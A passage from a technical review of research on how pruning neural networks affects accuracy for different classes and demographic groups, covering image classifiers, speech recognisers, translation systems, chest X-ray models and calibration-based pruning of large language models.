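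|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery ticket | 26% | 85.5% → 85.9% | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Lottery ticket | 6.9% | 85.5% → 84.1% | 1.03 | 1.11 |
| Lottery ticket | 3.5% | 85.5% → 81.1% | 1.24 | 1.37 |
| Lottery ticket | 1.2% | 85.5% → 66.9% | 1.91 | 2.92 |
| CHIP | 57% | 88.6% → 93.4% | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| CHIP | 30% | 88.6% → 92.0% | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| CHIP | 12% | 88.6% → 88.2% | 0.99 | 1.04 |
| CHIP | 5.2% | 88.6% → 82.4% | 1.49 | 1.66 |

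Lottery ticket subnetworks that kept at least 13% of the weights were at most 0.2 points less accurate than the dense network, and some were slightly more accurate. Their slopes were between 0.93 and 1.01. The slope first rose clearly above 1 at 6.9% of the weights, when accuracy had dropped by 1.4 points. So by this measure, the subnetworks accurate enough to count as tickets did not widen the gaps between classes.

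This result is among the most direct evidence on tickets and class gaps, but the dense networks reached only 85.5% accuracy, while the same architecture reached 93.4% after pruning in the CHIP experiment. Ma and colleagues' objection that tickets often match only badly trained networks therefore applies here. Like Kim's tests on CIFAR-10, the result concerns difficult classes, not rare ones.

Much of the 1.91 slope at the highest sparsity comes from dividing by a lower accuracy. In percentage points, a class that started 10 points behind the average would end up about 15 points behind, with its error rate roughly doubling from 24.5% to 48%. The error rate of a class that started 10 points ahead would quadruple, from 4.5% to 18%. The gap between the two classes would widen from 20 points to 30, while the ratio of their error rates would fall from 5.4 to 2.6. In every row of the table, the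 slope is lower than it would be if all classes had the same proportional change in error rates.

### Regression to the mean and extra training

The slopes below 1 have another possible explanation. A class may be ahead in a particular dense network partly by luck, because of the initial weights or the order of the training data. If pruning and fine-tuning partly redraw that luck, the class will tend to fall back towards its usual position even if removing weights has no effect. This is regression to the mean. If luck were redrawn completely, the expected slope would be

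α = lasting variance / (lasting variance + variance from luck).

In the dense ResNet-56 networks, recall varied between classes with a standard deviation of 6.2 points. If luck accounted for 1.6 points of this, the expected slope would be 1 − 1.6² / 6.2², or about 0.93. That equals the lowest slope among the lottery tickets. (The calculation assumes that those networks had a similar spread between classes, which the paper does not report.)

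Chance could plausibly account for 1.6 points, because Good and colleagues' networks seem to have varied more than Jordan's formula predicts. By that formula, a well-trained CIFAR-10 network should vary by only about half a point on a class of 1,000 images. The unpruned ResNet-110 networks averaged 88.9% accuracy in the magnitude pruning experiments and 87.6% in those on undecayed pruning. If both figures are averages of 30 networks trained in the same way, single networks probably differed by a couple of points or more.

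Regression to the mean by itself would change which classes are ahead without bringing them closer together, so it cannot explain why the standard deviation between classes fell slightly at 50% sparsity in four of the five residual networks. It also cannot explain why the gaps widened at high sparsity, because luck lowers the slope.

The gaps may have narrowed because of the extra training after pruning rather than the removal of weights. In CHIP, accuracy rose by almost five points with 57% of the weights left, and the missing weights are unlikely to have caused such an improvement. The slope of 0.52 is also close to the 0.55 expected if further training had removed the same share of every class's errors.

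Fine-tuning dense networks for just as long without pruning them, then comparing accuracy across classes, would help separate the effect of pruning from that of longer training. Good and colleagues report no such control. Jin, Carbin and colleagues (2022) ran one for average accuracy in *Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization*. They repeated the full retraining schedule of iterative pruning on a VGG-16 without removing any weights. The retrained dense network was about as accurate as pruned networks that kept more than 1% of their weights. Over that range, the gains attributed to pruning could come from longer training with a learning rate that repeatedly rises and falls.

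Jin and colleagues compared training examples by how wrong the network was about them early in training. At the sparsity with the best accuracy, pruning and retraining reduced the loss most on the 20% of examples with the largest early errors, where the average effect was between 3.5 and 71 times as large as on the rest. The study did not compare class gaps, but difficult classes probably contain more of these examples, so better training could plausibly narrow those gaps.

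The same paper supplies direct evidence, missing from the memorization argument, that pruning limits what a network can memorize. When Jin and colleagues gave between 15% and 60% of the CIFAR-10 training images random wrong labels, the dense VGG-16 fitted the wrong labels almost as well as the right ones, but the pruned networks with the best accuracy fitted them much less well. The difference in training loss between wrongly and correctly labeled images was 0.03 to 0.13 in the dense networks and 1.38 to 2.97 in the pruned ones. Test accuracy improved because, in this case, the labels that the pruned networks failed to memorize were wrong.

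### Forty facial attributes

Iofinova and colleagues tested pruning on CelebA, a set of photographs on which earlier pruned networks had lost accuracy for older people and blond men. Each photograph has labels for 40 attributes, such as "smiling", "big nose" and "wearing earrings". The researchers trained a ResNet-18 to predict all 40 at once, with five random seeds and sparsities from 80% to 99.5%.

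The training procedure favored the pruned networks. Training lasted 100 epochs, and pruning began after the tenth, removing the smallest weights across the whole network. The network then trained at its final sparsity for the last 20 epochs, which gave it time to recover.

To measure bias, they used a version of bias amplification, which compares a network's answers with the true labels. For an attribute that is more common among women,

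bias amplification = (women's share of the people the network gives the attribute) − (women's share of the people who really have it).

Bias amplification measures how much a network exaggerates the link between an attribute and a group, but it does not show how many mistakes the network makes on each group. Suppose that 80 women and 20 men in a test set wear earrings, so women make up 80% of the wearers. If a network reports earrings on 81 women and 9 men, the women's share is 90% and the bias amplification is 10 points. If another network finds only 40 of the 80 women and 10 of the 20 men, the share is still 80% and the bias amplification is zero, although the network misses half of the people who wear earrings.

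The table shows averages over the attributes. A prediction counts as uncertain if the network's probability is between 0.1 and 0.9. The fourth column shows how often the network gives the rarer answer, as a percentage of how often that answer is correct.

| Sparsity | Accuracy | Uncertain predictions | Rarer answer given | Bias amplification, gender | Bias amplification, age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
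| Dense | 90.4% | 13.9% | 90% | 1.7 points | 0.6 points |
| 80% | 90.8% | 17.2% | 90% | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| 90% | 91.0% | 18.6% | 89% | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| 95% | 91.3% | 20.7% | 88% | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| 98% | 91.5% | 23.7% | 85% | 2.9 | 0.8 |
| 99% | 91.5% | 25.6% | 83% | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| 99.5% | 91.1% | 27.6% | 81% | 4.0 | 1.5 |

Even at 99% sparsity, the pruned networks were more accurate than the dense one. Bias amplification for gender rose 0.4 points by 90% sparsity and 0.7 points by 95%, then reached more than double its starting value by 99.5%. For the other two categories, labeled "chubby" and "pale skin" in CelebA, it stayed within one point of zero. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026), a study of speech models, summarizes the 2023 evidence similarly, saying that moderate pruning does not necessarily increase bias but that disparities appear for some attributes at high sparsity.

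The early rise of 0.7 points is small in absolute terms, but it puts bias amplification 40% above the dense network's level. These figures are averages, and results varied widely between attributes. For "oval face", bias amplification by gender rose from 4.2 points in the dense network to 6.3 at 95% sparsity and 17.0 at 99.5%. For "smiling", it stayed near zero throughout.

Positive and negative values can also cancel out in an average. For "wearing necklace", bias amplification by age fell from −2.2 points to −34.4. The network had almost stopped predicting necklaces, and the few people it still labeled as wearing one were young much less often than actual wearers. This large distortion lowers the average. Without this attribute, the average for age would have almost doubled by 95% sparsity, from 0.7 to 1.2 points, and reached 2.5 at 99.5%.

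The necklace result comes partly from a flaw in the data. People labelled the full photographs, but researchers usually train on versions cropped at the neck, which often removes necklaces and neckties from view. A network can then predict them only from other features. When Iofinova and colleagues trained on uncropped photographs, the bias amplification for necklaces at 98% to 99.5% sparsity was between −3.4 and −5.8 points.

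### One attribute or forty

Iofinova and colleagues trained separate networks for seven attributes and found that pruning made little difference to their bias. Even before pruning, these networks were about as biased as networks trained on all 40 attributes together and pruned to 99.5% sparsity. For "oval face", the dense single-attribute network's bias amplification by gender was 15 points, compared with 4 for the dense network trained on all 40. For "big nose", it was 11 points, compared with 3.

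They suggest that having to predict many attributes makes a network learn more varied features and rely less on gender. At very high sparsity, too few weights remain for such variety, and the advantage disappears. Training on just two labels, the attribute and the identity category, did not help, which fits this idea. But the single-attribute networks trained for 20 epochs and the joint ones for 100, so training length may account for some of the difference.

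The contrast also shows why "pruning did not increase bias" can be weak evidence that a pruned network has low bias. The single-attribute networks did well when measured by the change in bias from the dense model, but the joint networks had lower or about equal bias after pruning at every sparsity.

In another test, Iofinova and colleagues created a false cue by turning photographs grey or adding a yellow square, mostly in one class of the training images. They then tested the networks on images where the cue was equally common in both classes. Both dense and pruned networks learned to rely on the cue, and reliance grew only slightly with sparsity. Ordinary training was enough to produce most of this bias, as Sagawa and colleagues' results would suggest.

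### Uncertain predictions and shifted thresholds

Iofinova and colleagues link the rise in bias to uncertainty. In the joint networks, uncertain predictions doubled between the dense network and 99.5% sparsity, and bias amplification also rose. In the single-attribute networks, uncertainty and bias amplification were both high from the start and changed little. The pruned networks' outputs for different attributes also became easier to predict from one another, which would happen if the networks relied on fewer shared features. These findings are correlational, but uncertainty could produce bias through a simple mechanism.

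Suppose 70 women and 30 men have an attribute, and the network predicts the attribute when its probability exceeds 0.5. An uncertain network predicts it mainly for the most typical cases, say 60 of the women and 15 of the men, so women make up 80% of its positive predictions instead of 70%. If a lower threshold adds another 10 women and 15 men, both the total number of positive predictions and the share of women are correct.

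Iofinova and colleagues set the threshold for each attribute so that the number of positive predictions on a validation set matched the true number. This needs attribute labels but no information about anyone's gender or age. It reduced bias amplification at every sparsity and almost eliminated it up to 90% sparsity. Much of the bias in moderately pruned networks therefore came from the threshold, which engineers can correct without retraining. Menon and colleagues found something similar for large dense networks. However, matching the share of positive predictions does not guarantee equal error rates, because false positives in one group can offset people the network missed.

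Their other remedy replaces the answers on the most uncertain images with fixed labels. They used the dense network to choose these images, and did so only for attributes where that network already amplified bias. Using correct labels for the most uncertain 5% of images lowered the 99.5% sparse network's average bias amplification by 23%, and using them for 10% lowered it by 35%. Using the dense network's answers instead of correct labels also worked at 99% and 99.5% sparsity, but worked less well in denser networks, which had little added bias to remove.

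These overrides were a simulation on the test set. A company could override predictions with stored labels only for images it already has. For new images, it would have to run the dense network or ask a person whenever a prediction was uncertain, which would lose some of the savings from pruning.

Iofinova and colleagues repeated the main experiments with pruning applied to a trained network, with patterns such as 2:4 that suit graphics chips, and with two other architectures. The results were similar, although the smaller MobileNet began to degrade at slightly lower sparsity.

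### Rare animals

CelebA and CIFAR-10 provide little evidence about rare classes. Iofinova and colleagues' test on iWildCam is more useful. The dataset contains automatic-camera photographs of 182 kinds of animal, some of which appear fewer than ten times in the training data and others more than 1,000 times.

They measured F1, which combines missed examples and false alarms, and weighted every class equally. On new photographs from the same cameras, the average was 50.1% in the dense network, 51.6% at 80% sparsity and 50.1% at 90%. It fell to 48.2% at 95% and 43.7% at 98%. F1 hardly changed for classes with more than 50 test images, even at high sparsity, but fell a lot for those with 6 to 50. The rarest classes scored so low in the dense network that they had little to lose. With photographs from new cameras, classes of every size lost accuracy, but the smaller ones lost more.

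This supports the claim that pruning disproportionately harms rare classes, but only at 95% sparsity and above. The F1 score used here weights rare and common animals equally, so the average fell when scores for the rare classes did. Ordinary accuracy would have made this drop harder to spot because common animals would have received most of the weight.

### Why the CelebA studies disagree

Hooker and colleagues concluded from the blond-hair task that pruning amplifies bias at every level they tested. Iofinova and colleagues used the same photographs and also a ResNet-18, but found almost no increase in bias up to 90% sparsity. They attribute the better accuracy of their sparse networks to global pruning and a longer schedule.

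Hooker and colleagues pruned every layer by the same percentage, and their model's accuracy at identifying blond hair fell from 94.7% to 94.1% at 90% sparsity and 93.4% at 95%. Pruning this way can turn small layers into bottlenecks, as it did in Frankle and Carbin's VGG-19.

Training length explains less of the difference between the two studies than it seems to. Hooker and colleagues trained their networks for about 16 epochs (10,000 steps of 256 images). The fairest comparison is with Iofinova and colleagues' single-attribute networks, which trained for 20 epochs, rather than their joint networks, which trained for 100. The single-attribute networks had about four epochs to recover at their final sparsity, while Hooker and colleagues' networks had about one and a half. Neither study varied the pruning rule and the schedule separately, so nobody can tell how much each contributed.

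Changing the measure is enough to reverse the conclusion. Hooker and colleagues reported error rates for men and women, and *ExMap* (2024), a paper on spurious correlations, lists the number of people in CelebA's test set with each combination of gender and hair colour. Together, these figures can be used to calculate bias amplification for the earlier networks.

| | True labels | Dense network | 95% sparsity |
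|---|---|---|---|
| Women classified as blond | 2,480 | 2,409 | 2,245 |
| Men classified as blond | 180 | 137 | 162 |
| Women's share | 93.2% | 94.6% | 93.2% |
| Bias amplification | – | +1.4 points | 0.0 points |
| Blond men missed | – | 113 | 122 |
| Other men wrongly classified as blond | – | 70 | 105 |

By this measure, pruning removed the bias. The pruned networks classified more men and fewer women as blond, which brought the shares back to their true values. But they also made more mistakes on men, missing nine more blond men than before and wrongly classifying 35 more men as blond. The shares were still correct because the two kinds of mistake cancelled out in the total.

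For the same attribute and sparsity, Iofinova and colleagues' joint networks went from 2.4 points of bias amplification to 2.8, so the earlier networks score better on their chosen measure. The earlier networks were not necessarily fairer, though, because they had become less accurate for both men and women. The two conclusions about blond hair therefore cannot be compared directly. Iofinova and colleagues' results show that careful pruning can keep average accuracy and add little stereotyping at 90% sparsity. Determining whether it also protects blond men from additional mistakes would require their networks' error rates for that group of 180 people.

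## Pruned speech, translation and medical models

Speech recognisers, translation systems and medical classifiers often have to run on phones or modest hospital computers, so engineers have practical reasons to prune them. Unlike CIFAR-10, their datasets also include naturally rare groups, such as some dialects, languages and diseases. Tests on these systems can therefore measure how much accuracy pruning loses for real speakers and patients. The losses are harder to explain, because real groups differ in several ways at once. Speakers of one dialect may also have worse microphones, and a rare disease may also be hard to see.

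### A speech recogniser with fewer layers

In *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar tested a speech recogniser with three parts. An encoder from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, turns sound into lists of numbers. A small connecting network converts these into input for a language model, Qwen2.5-3B, which produces the transcript. They removed the encoder's top layers two at a time, and after each removal trained the connecting network from scratch on 100 hours of English recordings. They left the rest of the encoder and the language model unchanged. This method is structured pruning and does not involve winning tickets.

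The recogniser was tested on 26,417 utterances from Fair-Speech, a set of voice commands by 593 people in the United States who reported their own ethnicity, gender, age, income and first language. Veliche, Huang and colleagues collected the commands by giving participants prompts and asking them to make up their own (*Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition*, 2024). The groups may therefore differ in wording as well as accent.

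The table shows the word error rate, in per cent, for the largest encoder, which has 32 layers. Word error rate is the number of words replaced, dropped or wrongly added, divided by the number of words spoken.

| Group | Speakers | Full encoder | 2 layers removed | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 180 | 27.2 | 28.1 | 34.3 | 42.8 | 51.0 |
| Middle Eastern or North African | 17 | 23.0 | 22.3 | 26.0 | 34.2 | 37.3 |
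| Native American | 105 | 21.5 | 19.0 | 22.1 | 29.0 | 33.5 |
| White | 124 | 20.6 | 20.1 | 22.7 | 28.4 | 31.7 |
| Hispanic | 63 | 20.0 | 19.2 | 22.5 | 27.5 | 33.9 |
| Asian | 82 | 13.7 | 13.1 | 16.3 | 22.2 | 26.5 |
| Native Hawaiian | 22 | 13.4 | 13.7 | 17.8 | 24.7 | 31.4 |
| Everyone | 593 | 21.6 | 21.1 | 25.2 | 32.0 | 37.6 |

Removing two layers lowered the overall error rate by half a point but raised Black speakers' error rate by 0.9 points. An engineer who looked only at the overall rate would prefer the pruned model.

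### Which gap, and which ratio

After eight layers were pruned, the gap in error rates between Black and Asian speakers had grown from 13.5 to 24.5 points, while the ratio between the rates had fallen from 1.99 to 1.92. If every group's error rate had grown by the overall factor of 1.74, the gap would have reached 23.5 points, so a proportional rise would account for most of the widening.

The gap between Black and white speakers, which the study does not emphasise, looks worse. It grew from 6.6 to 19.3 points, whereas an even proportional rise would have brought it to only 11.5, and the ratio rose from 1.32 to 1.61. So by both measures, pruning did harm Black speakers disproportionately compared with white speakers.

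The gap better measures the burden on users. Per 100 words, a Black speaker now gets about 24 more errors than before, and an Asian speaker about 13 more. The ratio is more useful for diagnosis, because it shows whether pruning did more than scale up the errors the model already made. The worst group's error rate matters more than either when deciding whether to deploy the model. Kolluri and colleagues treat a 40% error rate as the limit for a usable model. With six layers removed, the recogniser's average error rate is within that limit, at 32.0%, but its rate for Black speakers is above it, at 42.8%.

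### Gender, age, income and accent

Men had higher error rates than women before pruning, and the gap grew from 3.3 to 11.1 points over eight layers. The gap between speakers with low and high incomes grew from 5.9 to 7.2 points, though the ratio of their error rates fell from 1.36 to 1.24. The age gap narrowed, but only because the oldest group, which started with the highest error rate, had a smaller increase than the others (9.9 points, compared with 19.8 for speakers aged 31 to 45).

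These four findings are related because the attributes overlap. In Fair-Speech, men recorded far more of the Black group's utterances than women did, while women recorded far more of the Asian group's. Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, tested three unpruned recognisers on the same data and compared groups that differed in only one recorded attribute. The differences by gender, age and income disappeared, but Black speakers still had higher error rates. The growing gender gap in the pruned recogniser may therefore largely reflect the ethnic gap. Kolluri and colleagues analysed each attribute separately, so their results can't show whether it does.

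The results for accents were milder. On English recordings from Common Voice, a volunteer collection that also supplied the training data, pruning raised the error rate from 15.8% to 24.8% for speakers with Indian and other South Asian accents, and from 11.1% to 17.8% for speakers with American accents. The gap between the two groups grew by 2.3 points, but the ratio of their error rates barely changed, from 1.42 to 1.39. Overall error rose at the first pruning step, so the loss was visible in the average. In Dutch, Belgian speakers had between 1.1 and 1.3 times the error rate of speakers from the Netherlands at every pruning level. The Danish model made errors on more than a third of words even before pruning, and too few recordings had group labels for a useful comparison.

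### Encoder size and low-rank adaptation

Removing two layers raised overall error from 20.4% to 22.7% with the 24-layer encoder and from 26.8% to 37.6% with the 12-layer one. These are not equal amounts of pruning, since two layers are a twelfth of the larger encoder and a sixth of the smaller one. Black speakers had the highest error rate at every encoder size and depth.

The researchers also tried low-rank adaptation, which adds small trainable matrices to the language model and leaves its original weights fixed. It lowered every group's error rate at every depth, except that Native Hawaiian speakers did slightly worse with the full encoder and with two layers removed. With eight encoder layers removed, adaptation lowered the error rate by 5.9 points for white speakers, 4.3 for Asian speakers and 1.7 for Black speakers, which widened the gap between Black and Asian speakers to 27.1 points.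 The adapted models trained for twice as many passes through the data, so some of the improvement may come from longer training.

With adaptation, removing two layers raised the overall error rate from 17.7% to 18.9%. Therefore, only one encoder size, and only without adaptation, showed the average improving while one group got worse.

### How secure the speech results are

That result is also the least secure statistically. Each depth has a new connector trained with a single random seed, so chance in training could account for changes of 0.5 and 0.9 points, and the significance test doesn't address this. The test also treats utterances as independent, which Herron and colleagues warn against, even though 180 people produced the Black group's 7,799 recordings, about 43 each. If the changes in one speaker's utterances had a correlation of 0.05 (an invented figure), the standard error would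 be about 1.8 times as large, and p would rise from 0.009 to about 0.09. Veliche and colleagues avoided this problem in their own analysis by giving each speaker a separate baseline error rate.

The rise of 23.8 points for Black speakers after eight layers are pruned is far too large for either objection to explain. Results for the smallest groups are less reliable. Herron and colleagues estimate that detecting a ten-point difference takes about 35 speakers per group, and Fair-Speech has only 22 Native Hawaiian speakers.

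The unpruned recogniser was also not very good. Veliche and colleagues measured error rates of 9.5% for Black speakers and 3.7% for Asian speakers when they used the same large encoder with Whisper's own decoder. Even the small version of Whisper had rates of 17.0% and 4.9%. Different rules for cleaning up transcripts may explain part of the difference, but an engineer who needs a compact English recogniser would probably do better with small Whisper than with any of these pruned systems. The study also covers only one language model and one way of choosing layers, from the top down.

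### Removing single weights from Whisper

In *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) pruned complete Whisper models without retraining them. The original and pruned versions of each model come from the same trained weights, so random variation from retraining cannot explain any difference between them. The pruning method, Wanda, scores each weight by multiplying its size by the typical size of its input, then removes the lowest-scoring weights.

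Removing half the weights of the largest model raised Black speakers' error rate on Fair-Speech by 7.9 points, from 9.8%. Asian speakers' rate rose by 0.4 points, from 3.3%, and white speakers' did not change. The gap between Black and Asian speakers more than doubled, and the ratio of their error rates rose from 3.0 to about 4.7. If each error takes five seconds to correct, the difference in correction time grew from 30 to 64 seconds per minute of speech. A slower decoding method that considers several transcripts at once reduced the increase in the gap from 111% to 86%. The ethnic differences remained after the researchers adjusted for background noise.

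This is the clearest evidence in speech that pruning can reduce accuracy for one group while barely changing it for others. The cause is unknown. Wanda used 128 utterances from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, to measure typical inputs. If these contain little Black American speech, the method may underestimate the importance of weights used to recognize it. Ginjala and colleagues suggest testing this by varying the calibration data.

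The ratio of the worst-served group's error rate to the best-served group's fell by 56% in the smallest of five models and rose by 58% in the largest, with the change shifting steadily from a fall to a rise as model size increased. In the small models, the ratio fell because the best-served group's error rate rose by a larger factor than the worst-served group's. In the second-smallest model, the ratio fell by 34%, but the gap in error rates between Black and Asian speakers still grew by 24%.

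Quantization to 8 bits had little effect, with significant changes in 7 of 427 group comparisons. At 4 bits, the smallest model sometimes got stuck repeating phrases or produced far too much text. For speakers with a Kanuri accent, from West Africa, this happened in 20 of 66 recordings, up from 3. The largest model still worked well at 4 bits. For that model, quantization did less harm than pruning half the weights and saved more memory, since 4-bit weights take a quarter of the original memory and half-pruned weights take at least half.

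Pruning can reduce accuracy unequally across groups even when they have equal amounts of training data. *Tiny, always-on and fragile* (2022) describes 12,168 pruned models for keyword spotting, the task of recognising single spoken commands on a device. Training batches contained equal numbers of male and female speakers, but according to the survey *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), removing more than half of the weights could sharply widen the gap between women and men. The survey also cites work in which pruning whole rows of weights made speech representations less biased.

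### Translation into languages with little data

Ahia, Kreutzer and Hooker (2021), in *The Low-Resource Double Bind*, trained separate networks to translate English into Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and German. The training text came from religious magazines, with about 212,000 sentence pairs for Hausa and 1.9 million for German. A second set of experiments used 200,000 pairs for every language. They gradually pruned the smallest weights during training, up to 98% sparsity, and measured quality by BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation's word sequences match those of a human translation.

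One test set contained sentences that occur often across African languages, and another was a random sample. Networks at 50% to 80% sparsity kept at least 95% of the dense network's score. At 90% sparsity and above, quality fell faster on the random sentences than on the frequent ones, which suggests that heavy pruning reduces quality more on unusual sentences.

The German results complicate this. The table shows BLEU scores for dense networks and networks at 90% sparsity, with sentences grouped by how common their words are in the training data.

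| Sentences | Training data | Frequent test sentences | Random test sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarest words | 62.0 → 24.9 | 31.4 → 29.5 | 22.4 → 23.1 |
| Middle | 80.1 → 26.8 | 35.4 → 34.7 | 24.0 → 23.6 |
| Commonest words | 78.9 → 28.6 | 48.6 → 48.1 | 25.5 → 24.9 |

Performance on training sentences with rare words collapsed after pruning, as Ahia and colleagues stress, but it fell even more on the other training sentences. The pruned network had memorized less of both groups. On the random test set, it translated sentences with rare words slightly better than the unpruned network did. Feldman's theory predicts a loss on those test sentences if memorizing training sentences helps with similar new ones, so memorization apparently helped very little in this corpus.

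Memorizing less helped on unfamiliar text. Ahia and colleagues also tested the networks on software documentation, translations of the Quran, web pages and Wikipedia. With 200,000 training sentences, networks at 90% sparsity beat the dense ones in all four languages. The advantage disappeared with the full German data. The dense networks had clearly overfitted to religious magazines, so other remedies for overfitting might have worked as well as pruning.

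Pruning barely changed human ratings of the translations. On a scale from 1 to 6, German scores fell by about 0.1 points at 90% sparsity, Yoruba scores did not change, and Igbo and Hausa scores stayed level or rose slightly.

A single network for many languages seems more vulnerable to pruning. In *What Do Compressed Multilingual Machine Translation Models Forget?*, Mohammadshahi, Nikoulina and colleagues (2022) pruned M2M-100, which has 12 billion weights and covers 100 languages. Removing 30% of the weights lowered the average score from 22.4 to 21.0, and the languages with the least training data lost the largest share of their score. Removing 45% lowered the average to 15.1. Ahia and colleagues' networks tolerated much heavier pruning, but those networks were trained further afterwards and M2M-100 was not, so we can't tell from these two studies how much of the damage comes from languages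 sharing one network.

Pruning improved some translations, mostly for languages with a moderate amount of data. For example, the dense model translated an Afrikaans sentence about railway tracks as a list of vegetables, while the pruned model translated it almost correctly. Mohammadshahi and colleagues think pruning removed mismatched sentence pairs that the model had memorized from its training data.

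They also tested whether translations give people the right gender, as when "her" refers to a doctor. With F_m and F_f as the F1 scores for men and women, their measure is

(F_m − F_f) / (F_m + F_f).

It rose from 17.4% to 21.7% at 30% sparsity and 29.0% at 45%. The increase at 30% was large even for French and German, which have plenty of training data, so a shortage of text in the target language cannot fully explain it.

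### Chest X-rays and rare diseases

In *How Does Pruning Impact Long-Tailed Multi-Label Medical Image Classifiers?*, Holste, Jiang and colleagues (2023) used two collections of chest X-rays, one with 112,120 images and the other with 257,018. An X-ray can show several diseases at once, and the number of training images per label ranges from under 100 to over 70,000. For each collection, they trained 30 ResNet-50 networks, then removed the smallest weights in steps of 5%. They did not retrain the networks after pruning, so retraining adds no noise to the results, as in the Whisper experiment.

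Average performance did not fall significantly until 65% sparsity in the first collection and 60% in the second. Performance on rare diseases generally fell at lower sparsity. The rank correlation between a disease's frequency and the sparsity at which the model had lost a fifth of its score on that disease was 0.61 in one collection and 0.93 in the other. Frequency also correlated with the size of the loss at 95% sparsity, at 0.75 in both collections.

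The score exaggerates this pattern. Average precision measures how well a network ranks X-rays with a disease above those without it, and random ranking scores roughly the disease's share of the images. In the first collection's test set, the label "No Finding" applies to 38% of images and the rarest disease to 0.3%. If the dense network scored a hypothetical 0.6 on both, a pruned network that ranked X-rays at random would lose 37% of that score on the common label and more than 99% on the rare one. Some correlation with frequency would therefore appear at very high sparsity even if pruning equally destroyed the network's ability to recognise each disease. This problem also affects the loss of the first fifth, but less.

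Diseases that often occur together also tended to deteriorate together. For each pair, Holste and colleagues calculated the mean squared difference between the two curves of loss against sparsity, and fitted

difference = 0.27 + 0.21 D − 0.05 C − 0.31 D × C.

D is the difference in log frequency. C is the fourth root of the share of X-rays showing both diseases, among those showing at least one. Emphysema and pneumomediastinum (air in the middle of the chest) differ considerably in frequency, and that alone would predict a difference of 0.58. The measured difference was only 0.18, and the two diseases occur together relatively often, in about 2% of the X-rays that show either. Pruning may reduce accuracy less on a rare disease if the network recognises it by the same features as a more common disease that occurs with it. But the regression's 190 pairs come from only 20 curves, so its significance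 tests overstate the strength of the evidence.

The team then picked out the 5% of X-rays on which the ranking of diseases changed most at 90% sparsity. The five rarest diseases appeared 3 to 15 times as often in these images as in the others. Six radiologists each examined 40 X-rays, half of them from this set.

| Radiologists' judgement | Most changed | Others | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully agree with the label | 55% | 57.5% | 0.35 |
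| Image quality (1 to 5) | 3.6 | 3.8 | 0.09 |
| Difficulty of diagnosis (1 to 5) | 2.5 | 2.05 | 0.25 |

The paper's abstract says that radiologists found the changed images noisier, poorer in quality and harder to interpret, but none of these differences is statistically significant. The radiologists' limited agreement with the labels on ordinary images is more worrying. If more than 40% of those labels lack their full agreement, some of the measured "forgetting" may be a failure to reproduce wrong labels.

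### Follow-up work in medicine

Holste and colleagues tested one pruning rule on one architecture. *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (Khalid, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to four rules and two architectures. It also added a skin lesion dataset with eight classes, in which the most common class has 54 times as many training images as the rarest. Rare classes generally lost accuracy earlier than common ones under every rule, even random pruning. This study also uses average precision, so its results are subject to the same exaggeration.

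SNIP, which keeps the weights with the largest estimated effect on the loss, preserved rare classes best. But SNIP and one other method pruned the networks before they were trained on medical images, while magnitude and random pruning removed weights after training, with no retraining. SNIP's advantage may therefore come from training after pruning rather than from how it selects weights. Rare classes fell behind even when training followed pruning, so damage that retraining could easily repair can't be the full explanation.

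Khalid and colleagues also compared heat maps of the image regions that drove each prediction. The maps changed more under some pruning rules than others, and the amount of change had no consistent relation to how common the disease was.

None of these studies separates the effect of a disease being rare from the effect of it being hard to recognise. Researchers could separate the two by deleting most of the training images of a common, easily recognised disease, retraining, and checking whether pruning then lowers accuracy on it as it does on naturally rare diseases. *Enhancing Fairness in Skin Lesion Classification for Medical Diagnosis Using Prune Learning* (2025) instead proposes using pruning to make diagnoses less biased, by removing the parts of a network that focus excessively on certain features.

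## Pruned large language models

Engineers usually prune large language models in one pass because retraining them takes a lot of computation. Common methods select weights to remove by running a small sample of text, called calibration text, through the model. The sample is usually 128 passages of English web text.

Studies of pruned language models often merge the question of whether pruning reduces accuracy more for some languages or groups than for others with the question of whether it makes the model's answers more stereotyped. Either effect can occur without the other. For example, a model can lose most of its accuracy in Swahili while its answers about women drivers stay the same, or keep its exam scores while predicting more often that a woman will fail her driving test.

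### Scoring weights with a calibration text

Wanda, the method that harmed Black speakers' transcripts in the Whisper experiment, gives the weight Wᵢⱼ from input j to unit i the score

|Wᵢⱼ| × ‖Xⱼ‖.

Xⱼ lists the values of input j for every token (a word or part of a word) in the calibration text, and ‖Xⱼ‖ measures their overall size. A small weight on an input with large values can therefore rank above a large weight on an input with small values.

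In this invented example, a unit has four weights and pruning must remove two.

| Weight | Value | Input size, English text | Score | Input size, Swahili text | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 4 | 2.0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 5 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 12 | 1.2 | 12 | 1.2 |

Magnitude pruning would remove weights 3 and 4. Wanda removes weights 1 and 3 after English calibration, and weights 1 and 2 after Swahili calibration. English calibration therefore removes weight 3, which matters most for Swahili. With an equal mix of English and Swahili text, weights 2 and 3 score about 1.5 and 1.4, so the unit loses weight 4, which both languages use.

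SparseGPT, the other standard method, also adjusts the surviving weights to compensate for the ones it removes. Proskurina, Metzler and colleagues (2026), in *Debias-SparseGPT*, give its score as

Wᵢⱼ² / [H⁻¹]ⱼⱼ, with H = XXᵀ + λI.

H measures the strength of each input and how closely the inputs vary together, and λ is a small constant that stabilises the calculation. The score estimates the squared error left in the layer's output after the best adjustment.

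Suppose two inputs have size 1 and a correlation of 0.9 in English text. Removing a weight of 0.5 from the first input causes a squared error of 0.25. SparseGPT compensates by adding 0.45 to the second input's weight, which reduces the error to about 0.05. But if the two inputs are uncorrelated in Swahili text, the same adjustment raises the error to 0.5² + 0.45², or about 0.45, almost twice the error from removing the weight alone.

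### Calibrating in other languages

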